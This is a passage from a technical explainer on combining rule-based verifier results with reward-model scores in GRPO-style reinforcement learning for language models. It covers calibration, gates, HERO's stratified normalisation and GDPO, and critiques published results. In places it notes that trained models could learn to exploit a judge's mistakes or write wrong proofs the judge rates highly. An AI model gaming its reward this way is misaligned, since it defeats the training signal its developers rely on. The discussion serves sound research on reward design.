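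This guarantee covers only the order of the rewards. Suppose three correct answers score 7, 7 and −7, and a wrong one scores 7. Their rewards are 0.97, 0.97, 0.03 and −0.03, and their advantages are 1.00, 1.00, −0.94 and −1.06. The third correct answer ranks above the wrong one, but the update discourages it almost as strongly. A reward model with this much influence can still train the language model away from correct answers with low scores. Multiplying the sigmoid by a weight below 1 would reduce this effect.

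The formula has a second problem when scores drift upward. The sigmoid is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. At the original scores, A's reward is 0.26 higher than B's. If every score rises by 10, the difference shrinks to 0.003, even though the gap between their reward-model scores is unchanged. In a mixed group, training then depends almost entirely on the verifier. In a uniform group, GRPO would scale the remaining differences back up to full size, unless the small constant in its divisor was large enough to suppress them.

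Reward-model scores have no natural zero or unit, so the sigmoid's centre and steepness both depend on assumptions about their scale. Subtracting the group's mean score before applying the sigmoid would remove the dependence on the centre. Correct responses would still rank above incorrect ones, because the result still lies between 0 and 1. However, α would still have to suit the spread of the scores.

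Yang and colleagues had some protection from these problems. They kept only prompts with two to five correct answers in eight trials and sampled 32 answers per prompt in training, so uniform groups should have been rare at first. They also used a small KL penalty, which slows drift.

They trained their reward model on six answers per problem, each labelled correct or incorrect by its final result, and removed problems whose answers were all correct or all incorrect. The model was therefore not directly trained to rank one correct solution above another, which is what this formula uses it for. They report that the reward ranks answers within each class, but the published results are for finished models and do not isolate the reward's effect.

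### Fitting scores to the probability of correctness

The sigmoid formula turns a score into a value between 0 and 1, like a probability, but the formula isn't fitted to data. To calibrate the scores, the developer collects rollouts with known correctness and fits a function q(s) that gives the share of correct answers at each score s.

Platt scaling, the simplest version, uses the curve

$$q(s) = \sigma(as + b)$$

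and chooses a and b to make the observed labels as likely as possible. The Qwen formula has the same shape, with a fixed at 0.5 and b at 0. (Its −1 is the same for every answer and has no effect.) Isotonic calibration doesn't assume a curve. It fits the best set of steps that never go down as the score rises, which makes it more flexible but means it needs more labelled answers.

Tao and colleagues published their reward model's error rates at four thresholds, which is enough to build a rough step function. Those rates imply the following share of correct answers in each score range on their difficult problems.

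| Reward-model score | Share of answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | 14% |
| 1 to below 3 | 38% |
| 3 to below 5 | 54% |
| 5 to below 7 | 68% |
| 7 or more | 79% |

If the example's scores came from this reward model, the calibrated values for A, B, C and D would be 0.54, 0.38, 0.79 and 0.14. Adding them to the verifier's results gives 1.54, 1.38, 0.79 and 0.14. This is in correctness order, as it must be when the added score lies between 0 and 1 and its weight is below 1. (With a weight of exactly 1, a tie is possible at the extremes.)

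The scale now has a meaning, but the sum is hard to interpret. A and B have already passed the verifier. If the verifier is reliable, both are correct, and it is odd to give A a higher reward on the grounds that answers with its score are correct more often.

A calibrated value is more useful when the verifier makes mistakes, because the developer can then estimate the probability that an answer is correct given both its verdict and its score. The best rule-based checker in the earlier comparison accepted 68.4% of correct answers and no wrong ones, so about a quarter of the answers it rejected were correct. If its mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's, a rejected answer with a score of 7 or more has about a 54% chance of being correct, and one with a score below 1 has about a 5% chance. A and B would each get a reward of 1, C would get 0.54 because the checker may have wrongly rejected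 it, and D would get 0.05.

The verifier's mistakes and the reward model's may well be related, since an odd format could cause errors in both. A careful developer would label a sample of rejected answers by hand and fit the curve to those labels. The verifier's own labels would be useless here because every rejected answer is already labeled wrong.

Calibrating with one curve for all prompts also ignores the offsets between their scores. And a step function is flat above its highest step, so if scores drift upward, every answer may end up with the same calibrated value of 79%.

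### Verifiers that return a probability

A language model acting as the verifier can supply a score between 0 and 1 directly. Su and colleagues show it the last step of a solution and a reference answer, and ask whether the two match. A binary reward uses the judgement itself, while a soft reward uses the probability the verifier gives to a positive judgement, so a confident yes may earn 0.98 and a doubtful one 0.6. This probability measures the verifier's confidence, but nobody has fitted it to observed rates of correctness, so it may still need calibration.

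Su and colleagues compared soft and binary rewards while training a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and on college exam questions from many subjects. They used two verifiers and three related reinforcement learning algorithms. The table gives accuracy on the exam questions.

| Verifier | Algorithm | Binary reward | Soft reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | REINFORCE | 27.3% | 31.2% |
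| 7 billion parameters | REINFORCE++ | 29.1% | 29.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | RLOO | 28.1% | 30.0% |
| 72 billion parameters | REINFORCE | 26.6% | 30.3% |
| 72 billion parameters | REINFORCE++ | 30.3% | 28.8% |
| 72 billion parameters | RLOO | 28.4% | 30.6% |

Soft rewards did better than binary rewards in four of the six comparisons, worse in one, and about the same in the other. In mathematics, the results never differed by more than 0.8 points. Su and colleagues suggest that the verifier gives most mathematical answers a score close to 0 or 1, which would make the soft and binary rewards nearly equal. The exam answers are more varied, so the verifier's intermediate scores carry more information.

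One weakness of the experiment is that the 72-billion-parameter verifier, whose judgements had trained the smaller verifier, also graded the final tests. Su and colleagues checked beforehand that it agreed closely with GPT-4o, which reduces the concern, but the trained models could still have learned to exploit the larger verifier's mistakes.

They also tested a soft reward without a verifier model, which measured the fraction of all the words in the answer or the reference that appeared in both. Training with it did much worse than training with a simple rule that checked whether the answer contained the reference. Under REINFORCE, mathematics accuracy was 41.7% with word overlap and 57.2% with the rule. Extra words lower the overlap even when the answer is right, so the score does not mean the same thing as the verifier's, although both lie between 0 and 1.

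### Ranks and quantiles

The last remedy ignores the size of the scores and keeps only their order. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR*, rank the N rewards in a group from lowest to highest and replace each with

$$\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\text{rank} - 0.5}{N}\right).$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a fraction into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.875 becomes 1.15. Tied rewards each get the average of their values, and if all the rewards in a group are equal, they all become 0.

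Chen and colleagues use this instead of GRPO's own standardisation. To combine two rewards, a developer would apply it to the reward model's scores and then add the verifier's results. In the example, the scores become 0.32, −0.32, 1.15 and −1.15. Multiplying these by a weight of 0.25 and adding the verifier's results gives rewards of 1.08, 0.92, 0.29 and −0.29.

The rank method prevents one extreme score from dominating the group. In a group of eight, ordinary standardisation can give an outlier a value as high as 2.65, while the rank method never exceeds 1.53. The reward-model score can therefore be given a larger weight. Any weight below 0.33 still ranks every correct response above every incorrect one, compared with 0.25 for ordinary standardisation.

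The drawback of ranking is that it discards the size of the gaps between scores. Scores of 4, 1, 7 and 0 give the same result as 4.02, 4.01, 4.03 and 4.00. Group standardisation, by contrast, keeps the proportions between gaps in the same group. In the example, C is as far above A as A is above B, but ranking turns these equal gaps into 0.83 and 0.64.

Chen and colleagues got mixed results when they trained a model that reads images as well as text, combining the rank method with a new way of dividing credit among tokens. Compared with GRPO, accuracy rose on three benchmarks, by 7.8 points on one of them, but fell on two, including a drop from 56.6% to 45.6%. The rank method alone produced gains of 0.2, 1.4 and 3.9 points on the first three. They didn't test it alone on the other two, and they took the GRPO figures from another paper.

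It is also unclear how far these results apply to a reward model. Chen and colleagues say that verifier rewards are often binary. When a group contains only two different rewards, ranking can only rescale them, so an experiment with binary rewards would not test how ranking changes the gaps between graded scores.

A related method compares each score with a fixed reference sample instead of with its own group. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, use it in image generation, where a model scores its own images and a panel of outside scorers checks some of them. Their reference sample was made before reinforcement learning began. They calculate the fraction of that sample that scored below the new image and apply Φ⁻¹ to it. They can then put a single panel score on the same scale as the model's own standardised scores without sending the rest of the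 group to the panel.

Converting a reward-model score to its percentile in a reference sample and then applying Φ⁻¹ keeps some information about the gaps between scores, because two nearly equal scores usually fall at nearly the same percentile. If A, B, C and D fall at the 60th, 25th, 90th and 10th percentiles, their values are 0.25, −0.67, 1.28 and −1.28. But if every score in a group exceeds the highest reference score, they all get the same value. The code also needs a cap at that point, because Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite.

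### Reference samples and when to refit

With sensible weights, these methods give similar advantages on the original scores but differ much more when the scores drift. The table applies each method, without refitting, to the original scores of 4, 1, 7 and 0 and to the later scores of 22, 13, 31 and 10. It uses μ = 0.25 for standardisation, ranks and quantiles, and assumes that every score in the reference sample is below 10.

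| Method | Advantages of A, B, C, D at first | After the drift | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, λ = 0.1 | 1.14, 0.57, −0.19, −1.53 | 0.91, −0.11, 0.80, −1.59 | None |
| Group standardisation | 1.14, 0.61, −0.26, −1.50 | Unchanged | None |
| Running standardisation, S = 3 | 1.14, 0.65, −0.33, −1.47 | 0.97, 0.00, 0.65, −1.62 | Recent scores |
| Sigmoid, α = 0.5 | 1.17, 0.70, −0.50, −1.37 | 1.00, 1.00, −0.99, −1.01 | None |
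| Calibrated steps | 1.05, 0.76, −0.31, −1.49 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | Rollouts with correctness labels |
| Ranks within the group | 1.07, 0.77, −0.39, −1.45 | Unchanged | None |
| Quantiles of a reference sample | 1.11, 0.67, −0.29, −1.49 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | Unlabelled reference scores |

The plain sum and the outdated running statistics give the reward model too much influence and reinforce C. The sigmoid, the calibrated steps and the reference quantiles lose the reward model's information, so the verifier determines which responses are reinforced, which is a safer way to fail. Group standardisation and ranks are unaffected. That is convenient if only the scale has changed, but the reward model then also keeps its full influence when its scores have moved into a range where it is unreliable.

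Running statistics update automatically, so the developer only has to choose how quickly old scores lose weight. To decide when to refit reference quantiles, the developer can track the share of new scores that fall in the top or bottom few per cent of the reference sample. If 30% of new scores lie above its 95th percentile, the sample is out of date. For a calibrated curve, the developer can label new rollouts and compare the predicted and observed shares of correct answers. Any refit should take effect between batches, so that all the answers in a group get their rewards from the same curve.

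Refitting corrects the scale of the reward model's scores but not their ranking, since each of these methods preserves the order (apart from ties). The ranking can also get worse during training. In Chen and Pan's image experiments, the rank correlation between a fixed judge and the outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the trained model moved away from its starting point. Retraining the judge on new images it had labelled itself helped only briefly, and the best agreement after each round fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

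Refitting the scale at that stage restores full influence to a reward model that no longer ranks responses well. It is better to repeat the ranking tests against human labels first, and refit only if the reward model passes.

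## Letting correctness decide first and the reward model rank what is left

A weighted sum keeps correct answers above incorrect ones only as long as the weight suits the reward model's scores. Some designs instead build that priority into the reward rule. The verifier first sorts the answers into correct and incorrect, and the reward model's score then affects only how answers in the same class compare. The simplest design is a gate, which gives an answer its reward-model score only if the answer passes the verifier.

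### Gates

In its most direct form, a gate multiplies the two signals:

$$r = v \cdot s.$$

Multiplying the score by correctness gives every incorrect answer a reward of 0. In the running example the rewards are 4, 1, 0 and 0, so C gains nothing from its score of 7. But the advantages are 1.68, −0.15, −0.76 and −0.76, so the update discourages B, a correct answer, because A's reward pulls the group mean above B's reward. A correct answer with a negative score would rank below every incorrect one, which can easily happen because a reward model's zero is arbitrary.

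A safer gate first converts the score into a quality rating q between 0 and 1, and guarantees every correct answer a minimum reward a:

$$r = v\,[a + (1-a)\,q].$$

The rating could be the sigmoid of half the score, as in the Qwen formula. With a = 0.6, the rewards are then 0.95, 0.85, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1.11, 0.88, −1.00 and −1.00. Every correct answer now ranks above every incorrect one for any positive a.

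As with the Qwen formula, the update can still discourage a correct answer that scores much lower than the other correct ones. To rule this out in every mixed group of N answers, a must be above (N−2)/(N−1), which is 0.67 for groups of four and 0.86 for groups of eight.

A gate can't distinguish C from D, so it provides no signal when every answer in a group is wrong. But it saves some compute, because the reward model only scores the answers that the verifier accepts.

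### An early gate with a guaranteed minimum

In *Improving Language Model Reasoning with Self-motivated Learning*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave wrong final answers a fixed negative reward and correct ones the larger of a fixed positive reward and the reward model's score. This gate involves no multiplication, and the reward model can raise a correct answer's reward but never lower it below the fixed amount.

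If the fixed rewards are 1 and −1, the example's rewards are 4, 1, −1 and −1. GRPO would give B an advantage of 0.12 because its reward is still just above the mean. But the scores have no upper limit, and a high enough score for A would push B below the mean again. Feng and colleagues used PPO, so this GRPO calculation only illustrates the rule.

To train the reward model, Feng and colleagues had the language model Llama 2 7B write explanations for both right and wrong answers to the same question. The reward model then learned to prefer the explanations that led to the right answer. They added the gate because the reward model still sometimes gave high scores to wrong explanations.

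They compared three rewards on seven datasets of arithmetic, date and commonsense questions, training a separate model for each dataset. Average accuracy was 63.5% before reinforcement learning, 70.3% with the reward model alone, 72.2% with correctness alone and 74.2% with the gate. The gate tied with correctness alone on one dataset and beat it on the other six.

These averages give small test sets as much weight as large ones. If we convert the percentages back into counts, the gated models answered 2,020 of the 2,770 test questions correctly, and the models trained on correctness alone answered 1,983. The gain is 1.3 percentage points, with a sampling error of about 1.2. The direction is consistent, but the evidence for a real improvement is weak.

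### A comparison of strict and lenient gates

A developer might want to partly reward good reasoning even when the final answer is wrong. In *H2R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) tested this on 151 competition-style math problems, each made of three linked questions. The model had to answer the last question, usually a proof. During training, its prompt could include solutions to the first two questions, and in the comparison of gates these were the official solutions.

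Proofs have no final number to check, so the OpenAI model o3-mini acted as the judge. It compared each proof with a human-written solution and returned a correctness verdict c of 1 or 0, along with a process score p from 1 to 5. Despite its name, the process score rates the reasoning as a whole rather than step by step. The reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.6 + 0.4\,\min(1,\,p/4) & \text{if } c = 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0. \end{cases}$$

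Tu and colleagues' hard gate gives a correct proof a reward of 0.7 if its process score is 1, and the full reward of 1 if the score is 4 or 5. Their soft gate can also give wrong answers a positive reward, and their ungated version adds the correctness and process terms.

| Design | Accuracy | Equivalent out of 46 problems | Wrong answers with a process score of at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 45.65% | 21 | 0.0% |
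| Soft gate | 41.30% | 19 | 18.7% |
| No gate | 39.13% | 18 | 34.2% |

The soft gate scored 4.35 points lower than the hard gate, and the ungated version scored 6.52 points lower. But the test set has 46 problems, so those gaps are only two and three problems. Changing the random seed can change the result by as much. Three hard-gate runs with the official solutions solved 20, 21 and 22 problems, and three runs without any solutions in the prompt solved 11, 15 and 16.

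The group size makes the comparison harder to interpret. Tu and colleagues sampled two answers per prompt and describe otherwise standard GRPO settings. With two answers, dividing by the standard deviation turns any two unequal rewards into advantages of +1 and −1, whatever the size of the gap. If one answer is correct and the other is wrong, all three designs produce the same update, as long as they give the correct answer the higher reward. The ungated version would meet that condition if it kept the weights of 0.6 and 0.4, because the judge's instructions cap a wrong answer's process score at 3. A wrong answer could then receive at most 0.3, and a correct one at least 0.7.

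The designs also agree when both answers are correct, so they differ only when both are wrong. In that case, the hard gate produces no update, while a version that rewards the process score reinforces whichever wrong answer the judge rated higher. The experiment therefore tests whether to grade wrong answers when every answer in the group is wrong, which is a narrower question than whether to use a gate.

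Tu and colleagues also varied the hard gate's minimum reward. By the same reasoning, this should not change any advantage when each group has two answers, so the differences in accuracy give an estimate of the noise. Averaged over three runs, accuracy was 42.75% with a minimum of 0.5, 45.65% with 0.6 and 42.03% with 0.7, a range of 3.6 points. The soft gate's deficit of 4.35 points is only slightly larger.

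The 34.2% in the table is better evidence for a gate than the accuracies are. Because of the cap, those wrong answers all had a process score of exactly 3, the highest they could get. The judge evidently rated many wrong proofs as reasonable, and a model could learn to write more of them if it were rewarded for them.

Such proofs still occurred under the hard gate, despite its 0.0%. If every wrong answer had scored 2 or less, the average process score over all answers could not have exceeded 3.4, but Tu and colleagues report 3.89. The 0.0% probably means that the hard gate never rewarded a wrong answer for its process score.

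Gating also depends on reliable correctness verdicts. Here one model supplied both the verdict and the process score, so a convincing but false argument could have earned a passing verdict and a high score. Two of the researchers checked 20 randomly chosen verdicts without seeing the judge's scores, and agreed with 19. Because the sample is so small, the true rate of agreement could be from about 76% to 99%.

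### Stratified normalisation, step by step

Tao and colleagues also put correctness first, but their method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), grades wrong answers as well as correct ones. Its main component, stratified normalisation, gives each group its own narrow range of rewards.

1. Split the group by the verifier's result. In the example, A and B form one class, with scores of 4 and 1, and C and D form the other, with scores of 7 and 0.
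2. Within each class, subtract the lowest score and divide by the difference between the highest and the lowest. This min–max rescaling gives the best answer in the class a 1 and the worst a 0, so A and C get 1, and B and D get 0.
3. Map the incorrect class onto the range from −α to α, and the correct class onto the range from 1 − β to 1 + β.

As a formula, the reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if } v = 0,\\[2ex] (1-\beta) + 2\beta\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if } v = 1. \end{cases}$$

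The minimum and maximum come from the answer's own class, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

With α = β = 0.05, the rewards for A, B, C and D are 1.05, 0.95, 0.05 and −0.05. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5025, which gives the advantages in the last row of the table.

| Design | Rewards of A, B, C, D | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
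| Raw product | 4, 1, 0, 0 | 1.68, −0.15, −0.76, −0.76 |
| Larger of score and fixed reward | 4, 1, −1, −1 | 1.59, 0.12, −0.86, −0.86 |
| Gate with a minimum of 0.6 | 0.95, 0.85, 0, 0 | 1.11, 0.88, −1.00, −1.00 |
| Stratified normalisation | 1.05, 0.95, 0.05, −0.05 | 1.09, 0.90, −0.90, −1.09 |

Stratified normalisation reinforces A slightly more than B. C's score of 7 makes its penalty slightly smaller than D's but cannot raise its reward above a correct answer's. Rescaling within each class also removes the scores' offset and scale, so the drifted scores of 22, 13, 31 and 10 from the earlier comparison would give exactly the same rewards.

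### When the ranges keep their promise

The highest possible reward for a wrong answer is α and the lowest for a correct one is 1 − β. Correctness order therefore holds in every group if

$$\alpha + \beta < 1.$$

Tao and colleagues' definition allows α and β to be as large as 1 each, but some values in that range break the order. With α = β = 0.6, for example, the rewards would be 1.6, 0.4, 0.6 and −0.6, and C would outrank B. They used much smaller values, 0.05 for easy-to-verify training problems and 0.1 for hard-to-verify or mixed ones.

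As with weighted sums and gates, a wrong answer can get a positive advantage even when every correct answer gets a higher reward. Take a group of eight with α = β = 0.1 and only one correct answer. If the reward model scores one wrong answer far above the other six, which have almost equal scores, the rewards are about 0.9 for the correct answer, 0.1 for the high-scoring wrong one and −0.1 for the rest. The mean is 0.05, so the high-scoring wrong answer gets an advantage of about +0.15 after dividing by the group's standard deviation.

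If α and β are equal, keeping them below 1/(2(N−1)) prevents wrong answers from getting a positive advantage in any mixed group of N answers. The limit is 0.17 for groups of four, 0.071 for eight and 0.033 for sixteen. Tao and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt for one model and sixteen for the other, so even 0.05 was above the limit for the second model. The limit is based on the worst case, and exceeding it would give a wrong answer only a small positive advantage. But a developer who increases the group size should consider narrowing the ranges too.

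### What the rescaling distorts

If a class has only one member, its score is both the minimum and the maximum, so the formula places it at the bottom of its range. If B had been wrong, A would have been the only correct answer, and its reward would have been 0.95, the lowest a correct answer can get, whatever its score.

Putting A at the bottom of its range has almost no effect under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation compensates for the lower reward. A's advantage is 1.725 with a reward of 0.95 and would be 1.726 with a reward of 1.05. Under mean-only normalisation the difference is larger, 0.72 against 0.80, so a developer using that variant may prefer to give a lone answer the middle of its range. The same applies when every answer in a class has the same score, since they all land at the bottom too.

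Like group standardisation, min–max rescaling stretches tiny differences. If A scored 4.01 and B scored 4.00, A would still get 1.05 and B 0.95, just as they would with scores of 4 and 1. The problem is worse here because a class is smaller than its group, and in a class of two the answers always get the highest and lowest values in the range.

In a mixed group the harm is small because the ranges are narrow. It could be serious in a uniform group, where the stretched differences are the only signal and GRPO scales them up. One remedy is a larger ε. With ε = 1, the gap of 0.01 would fill only about 1% of the range, while a gap of 3 would still fill 75% of it. The right ε depends on the unit of the scores, so it would need adjusting if the scores drifted.

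An outlier causes the opposite problem. If three wrong answers score 7, 6 and 0, their rewards are 0.05, 0.036 and −0.05. Adding a fourth wrong answer with a score of −50 changes the first three rewards to 0.05, 0.048 and 0.038, which nearly erases the differences among them.

The method also discards every comparison between the classes, such as the reward model's scoring C three points above A in the example. This protects training when the reward model is wrong, but it also limits how much the reward model can correct the verifier's mistakes. If C is a correct answer in an unusual format, its reward is at most 0.05, and the update still discourages it. Tao and colleagues say that HERO gives higher rewards to wrongly rejected answers. This is true relative to other rejected answers, but such an answer can get a clearly positive advantage only if the verifier has rejected most or all of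 the group.

With ranges this narrow, the reward model generally has little influence on mixed groups. In the example, differences within the two classes account for only 1% of the variance in the rewards, whereas in a uniform group they account for all of it. This fits the earlier suggestion that the method's gains come mainly from uniform groups.

### The weight on each prompt

HERO's second component gives some prompts more weight than others. Tao and colleagues measure how much the reward model's scores vary within a group, using their standard deviation σ_s, and compare it with a running average of that quantity over earlier groups. The weight is

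$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma_s - \bar\sigma_s)}}.$$

w approaches its maximum when the group's scores vary much more than average and its minimum when they vary much less. The constant k sets how sharply w changes between them.

The weight is meant to make prompts whose answers differ in quality count more in the update. Tao and colleagues call it a measure of difficulty, but it measures the spread of the reward model's scores. A problem so hard that every answer is equally bad would have a small spread and get a low weight.

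Tao and colleagues give two sets of values for the constants. In the main text, the minimum is 0.5, the maximum is 2 and k is 5. In the appendix, they are 0.4, 3 and 6. The example's scores have a standard deviation of 2.74, so if the running average were 2.5, the weight would be 1.65 with the first set and 2.50 with the second. Both sets appear in the October 2025 preprint and in the conference version.

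The formula also reintroduces the scores' arbitrary unit, which stratified normalisation had removed. With k = 5, a group whose standard deviation is one point above the average gets almost the maximum weight, and a group one point below gets almost the minimum. If the spread of all the scores tripled, the running average would adjust, but the differences between groups' standard deviations would also triple, so w would be close to its maximum or minimum for more groups.

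A more basic problem is that the weight may do nothing. HERO's final reward is the product of w and the rescaled reward, and w is the same for every answer in a group. Multiplying every reward in a group by w multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation by w, so

$$\frac{w\hat r_i - w\,\text{mean}(\hat r)}{w\,\text{std}(\hat r)} = \frac{\hat r_i - \text{mean}(\hat r)}{\text{std}(\hat r)}.$$

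With w = 2, the example's rewards become 2.1, 1.9, 0.1 and −0.1, but the advantages are still 1.09, 0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. The cancellation is inexact only because GRPO adds a small constant to the divisor, which has a negligible effect here.

The weight would work if it multiplied the advantages after normalisation. With w = 1.65, the advantages would be 1.81, 1.48, −1.48 and −1.81. It would also work with mean-only normalisation, which has no division to cancel it. Tao and colleagues describe the weight under a heading about reweighting advantages, but their equation applies w to the reward. They list GRPO as the training algorithm and don't say whether they changed its normalisation or applied w afterwards. A developer who copies the equation into a standard GRPO implementation will get stratified normalisation without prompt weighting.

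### How well HERO performed

Tao and colleagues tested HERO on two language models, Qwen3-4B-Base and the weaker OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base. They first trained each model with supervised learning on 2,000 of its own answers, keeping only those that reached the correct result, stayed in English and ended properly. Every reinforcement learning run for a given model then started from the same checkpoint.

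They trained on a mixed set of 1,000 easy-to-verify and 1,000 hard-to-verify problems, as well as the two sets of 2,000 described earlier. The reward model was AceMath-7B-RM, and the rule-based verifier was the version of math_verify that did best in the comparison of checkers.

Tao and colleagues used four easy-to-verify benchmarks and averaged accuracy on them over eight random seeds for sampling the answers. The two hard-to-verify sets are HardVerify-Math, the 250 problems they also used to compare checkers, and about 750 textbook problems they chose because automatic checking fails on them. On both hard sets, another language model compared one answer per problem with the reference answer. The table gives the average accuracy on each type of test, in per cent.

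| Training problems | Reward | Qwen, easy tests | Qwen, hard tests | OctoThinker, easy tests | OctoThinker, hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Before reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 47.1 | 33.3 | 27.0 |
| Easy to verify | Reward model alone | 56.4 | 54.6 | 38.1 | 28.7 |
| Easy to verify | Verifier alone | 58.3 | 57.1 | 37.6 | 30.3 |
| Easy to verify | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 40.1 | 32.6 |
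| Hard to verify | Reward model alone | 55.1 | 53.7 | 35.4 | 30.9 |
| Hard to verify | Verifier alone | 47.4 | 54.2 | 34.6 | 27.8 |
| Hard to verify | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 | 41.0 | 34.6 |
| Mixed | Reward model alone | 55.1 | 54.0 | 35.6 | 30.1 |
| Mixed | Verifier alone | 56.1 | 58.9 | 35.4 | 28.2 |
| Mixed | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 | 40.2 | 33.2 |

HERO had the highest average in all twelve comparisons. The largest gain came from training Qwen on easy-to-verify problems, where HERO beat the verifier by 3.7 points on the easy tests and 9.2 on the hard ones. When OctoThinker was trained on the same problems, HERO beat the verifier by only 2.5 and 2.3 points.

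The pattern reverses for hard-to-verify training problems. The combined reward beat the better single reward by 5.6 and 3.7 points with OctoThinker, but by only 1.7 and 2.3 with Qwen. Tao and colleagues attribute Qwen's smaller gains to the verifier, which rarely accepts an answer to these problems and so provides less of a foundation for the reward model. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why OctoThinker gained more under the same conditions.

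The Qwen model trained with the reward model alone has identical scores on all four easy benchmarks whether it was trained on hard-to-verify problems or mixed ones. This looks like a copying error, so at least one set of scores is probably wrong, but it doesn't affect HERO's own results.

HERO's lead is smaller over a better verifier. After training on easy-to-verify problems, a Qwen model scored 57.1% on the hard tests with rewards from the rule-based verifier, 62.5% with rewards from a general language model prompted to check answers, and 66.3% with HERO. Switching to the language-model verifier, which still gave only 1 or 0, therefore produced more than half of HERO's gain over the rule-based verifier. With mixed training problems, the gap between the language-model verifier and HERO was only 0.8 points, 63.3% against 64.1%.

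### How much of the gain could be chance

The hard-to-verify average combines two test sets. On the 250 problems of HardVerify-Math, Qwen scored 61.0% with the verifier and 73.2% with HERO, a gain of 12.2 points. On the textbook problems, the gain was 6.2 points, from 53.1% to 59.3%.

If a model answers each of 250 problems once and gets a fraction p of them right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{250}},$$

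which is 2.8 points at 73.2% and 3.1 points at 61.0%. Treating the two results as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 4.2 points. Both models answered the same problems, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. A gain of 12.2 points is about three standard errors, too large to be a likely accident of which answers the models happened to sample. (Some of the published percentages, including 61.0%, correspond to half an answer out of 250. Tao and colleagues may therefore have averaged more than one evaluation, which would also reduce the error.)

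On the same 250 problems, OctoThinker, unlike Qwen, scored lower with HERO (28.4%) than with the verifier (31.6%) after training on easy-to-verify problems. Its average was higher with HERO only because of the textbook problems, where it scored 36.7% with HERO and 28.9% with the verifier. The 3.2-point loss is within the sampling error, but the largest gain in the Qwen experiment did not recur with OctoThinker.

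Sampling error also does not account for differences between training runs. Two runs with the same reward can end up with different accuracy because they train on different rollouts, and Tao and colleagues report no repeated runs. The eight seeds on the easy tests vary only the answers sampled from a finished model.

Their training curves for Qwen on MATH500, one of the easy benchmarks, also warrant caution. At step 0, accuracy is 72.8% on the HERO curve and 69.2% on the verifier's. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, so the rewards can't explain this 3.6-point gap. At step 300, the scores are 84.2% and 80.2%, a gap of 4.0 points. Tao and colleagues describe an advantage of 4 to 8 points through most of training, but some of that may be evaluation noise. HERO does climb much faster early on. It passes 80% by step 30, while the verifier run reaches that level only near the end.

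The results favor the method for both models, so a real benefit is plausible, but its size is much less certain. Tao and colleagues published the method at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, but reviewers don't normally rerun experiments. An independent team could learn a lot by repeating the Qwen experiment on easy-to-verify problems with several training runs for each reward.

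*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the same principle to agents that repair software, where a test suite decides whether the final patch works. It proposes refining the rewards among attempts with the same test result, because two failed attempts can differ greatly in how well the agent debugged the problem. The paper does not test HERO itself.

### Removing the prompt weight and enlarging the reward model

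Tao and colleagues changed two parts of HERO separately, using Qwen and the easy-to-verify training problems. The last column covers only the 250 problems of HardVerify-Math.

| Version | Easy tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| HERO without the prompt weight | 60.8% | 69.4% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |
| HERO with a 72-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8% | 71.4% |

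Stratified normalisation without the weight produced 2.5 of the 3.7 points gained on the easy tests and 8.4 of the 12.2 gained on HardVerify-Math. It also did better than any of the weighted sums in the earlier test. So most of HERO's measured advantage doesn't depend on the weight, whose implementation is unclear.

Adding the weight raised accuracy by 1.2 and 3.8 points. If Tao and colleagues multiplied the reward by w and then used standard GRPO, the two versions were practically the same algorithm, and these differences came from chance. If they applied w to the advantages, the weight may have helped. We can't tell from the results which happened, because 3.8 points on 250 problems is less than one standard error of the difference.

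The larger reward model required far more compute than the 7-billion-parameter one but made little difference. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points on the easy tests and fell by 1.8 on HardVerify-Math, both small enough to be noise. Tao and colleagues conclude that HERO's gains come mainly from how it combines the rewards, not from the size of the reward model.

The larger reward model may have been no better at the ranking HERO uses it for, so the result doesn't show that reward-model quality is unimportant. AceMath-7B-RM was trained on solutions labelled by their final results, which mainly teaches a model to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. HERO uses the verifier for that and uses the reward model's scores only to rank answers within each class. Tao and colleagues didn't measure how well either reward model ranks answers within a class.

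## Normalising each reward separately and adding the advantages

Gates and stratified normalisation merge the two signals into one reward, which GRPO then turns into an advantage. Decoupled normalisation instead turns each signal into its own advantage and then adds the advantages. This puts the signals on one scale without needing running statistics, reference samples or labelled rollouts. But a shared scale doesn't give correctness priority, so a developer who wants that needs a further rule.

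### How GDPO computes an advantage

The best-known version is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) developed at NVIDIA. (Dr. GRPO is by a different Liu.) GDPO has three steps.

1. For each reward, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does for a single reward.
2. Multiply each result by a weight and add them up.
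3. Normalise the sums over the whole training batch, by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation.

With a verifier and a reward model, the first two steps give

$$A_i = w_v\,\frac{v_i - \text{mean}(v)}{\text{std}(v)} + w_s\,\frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)}.$$

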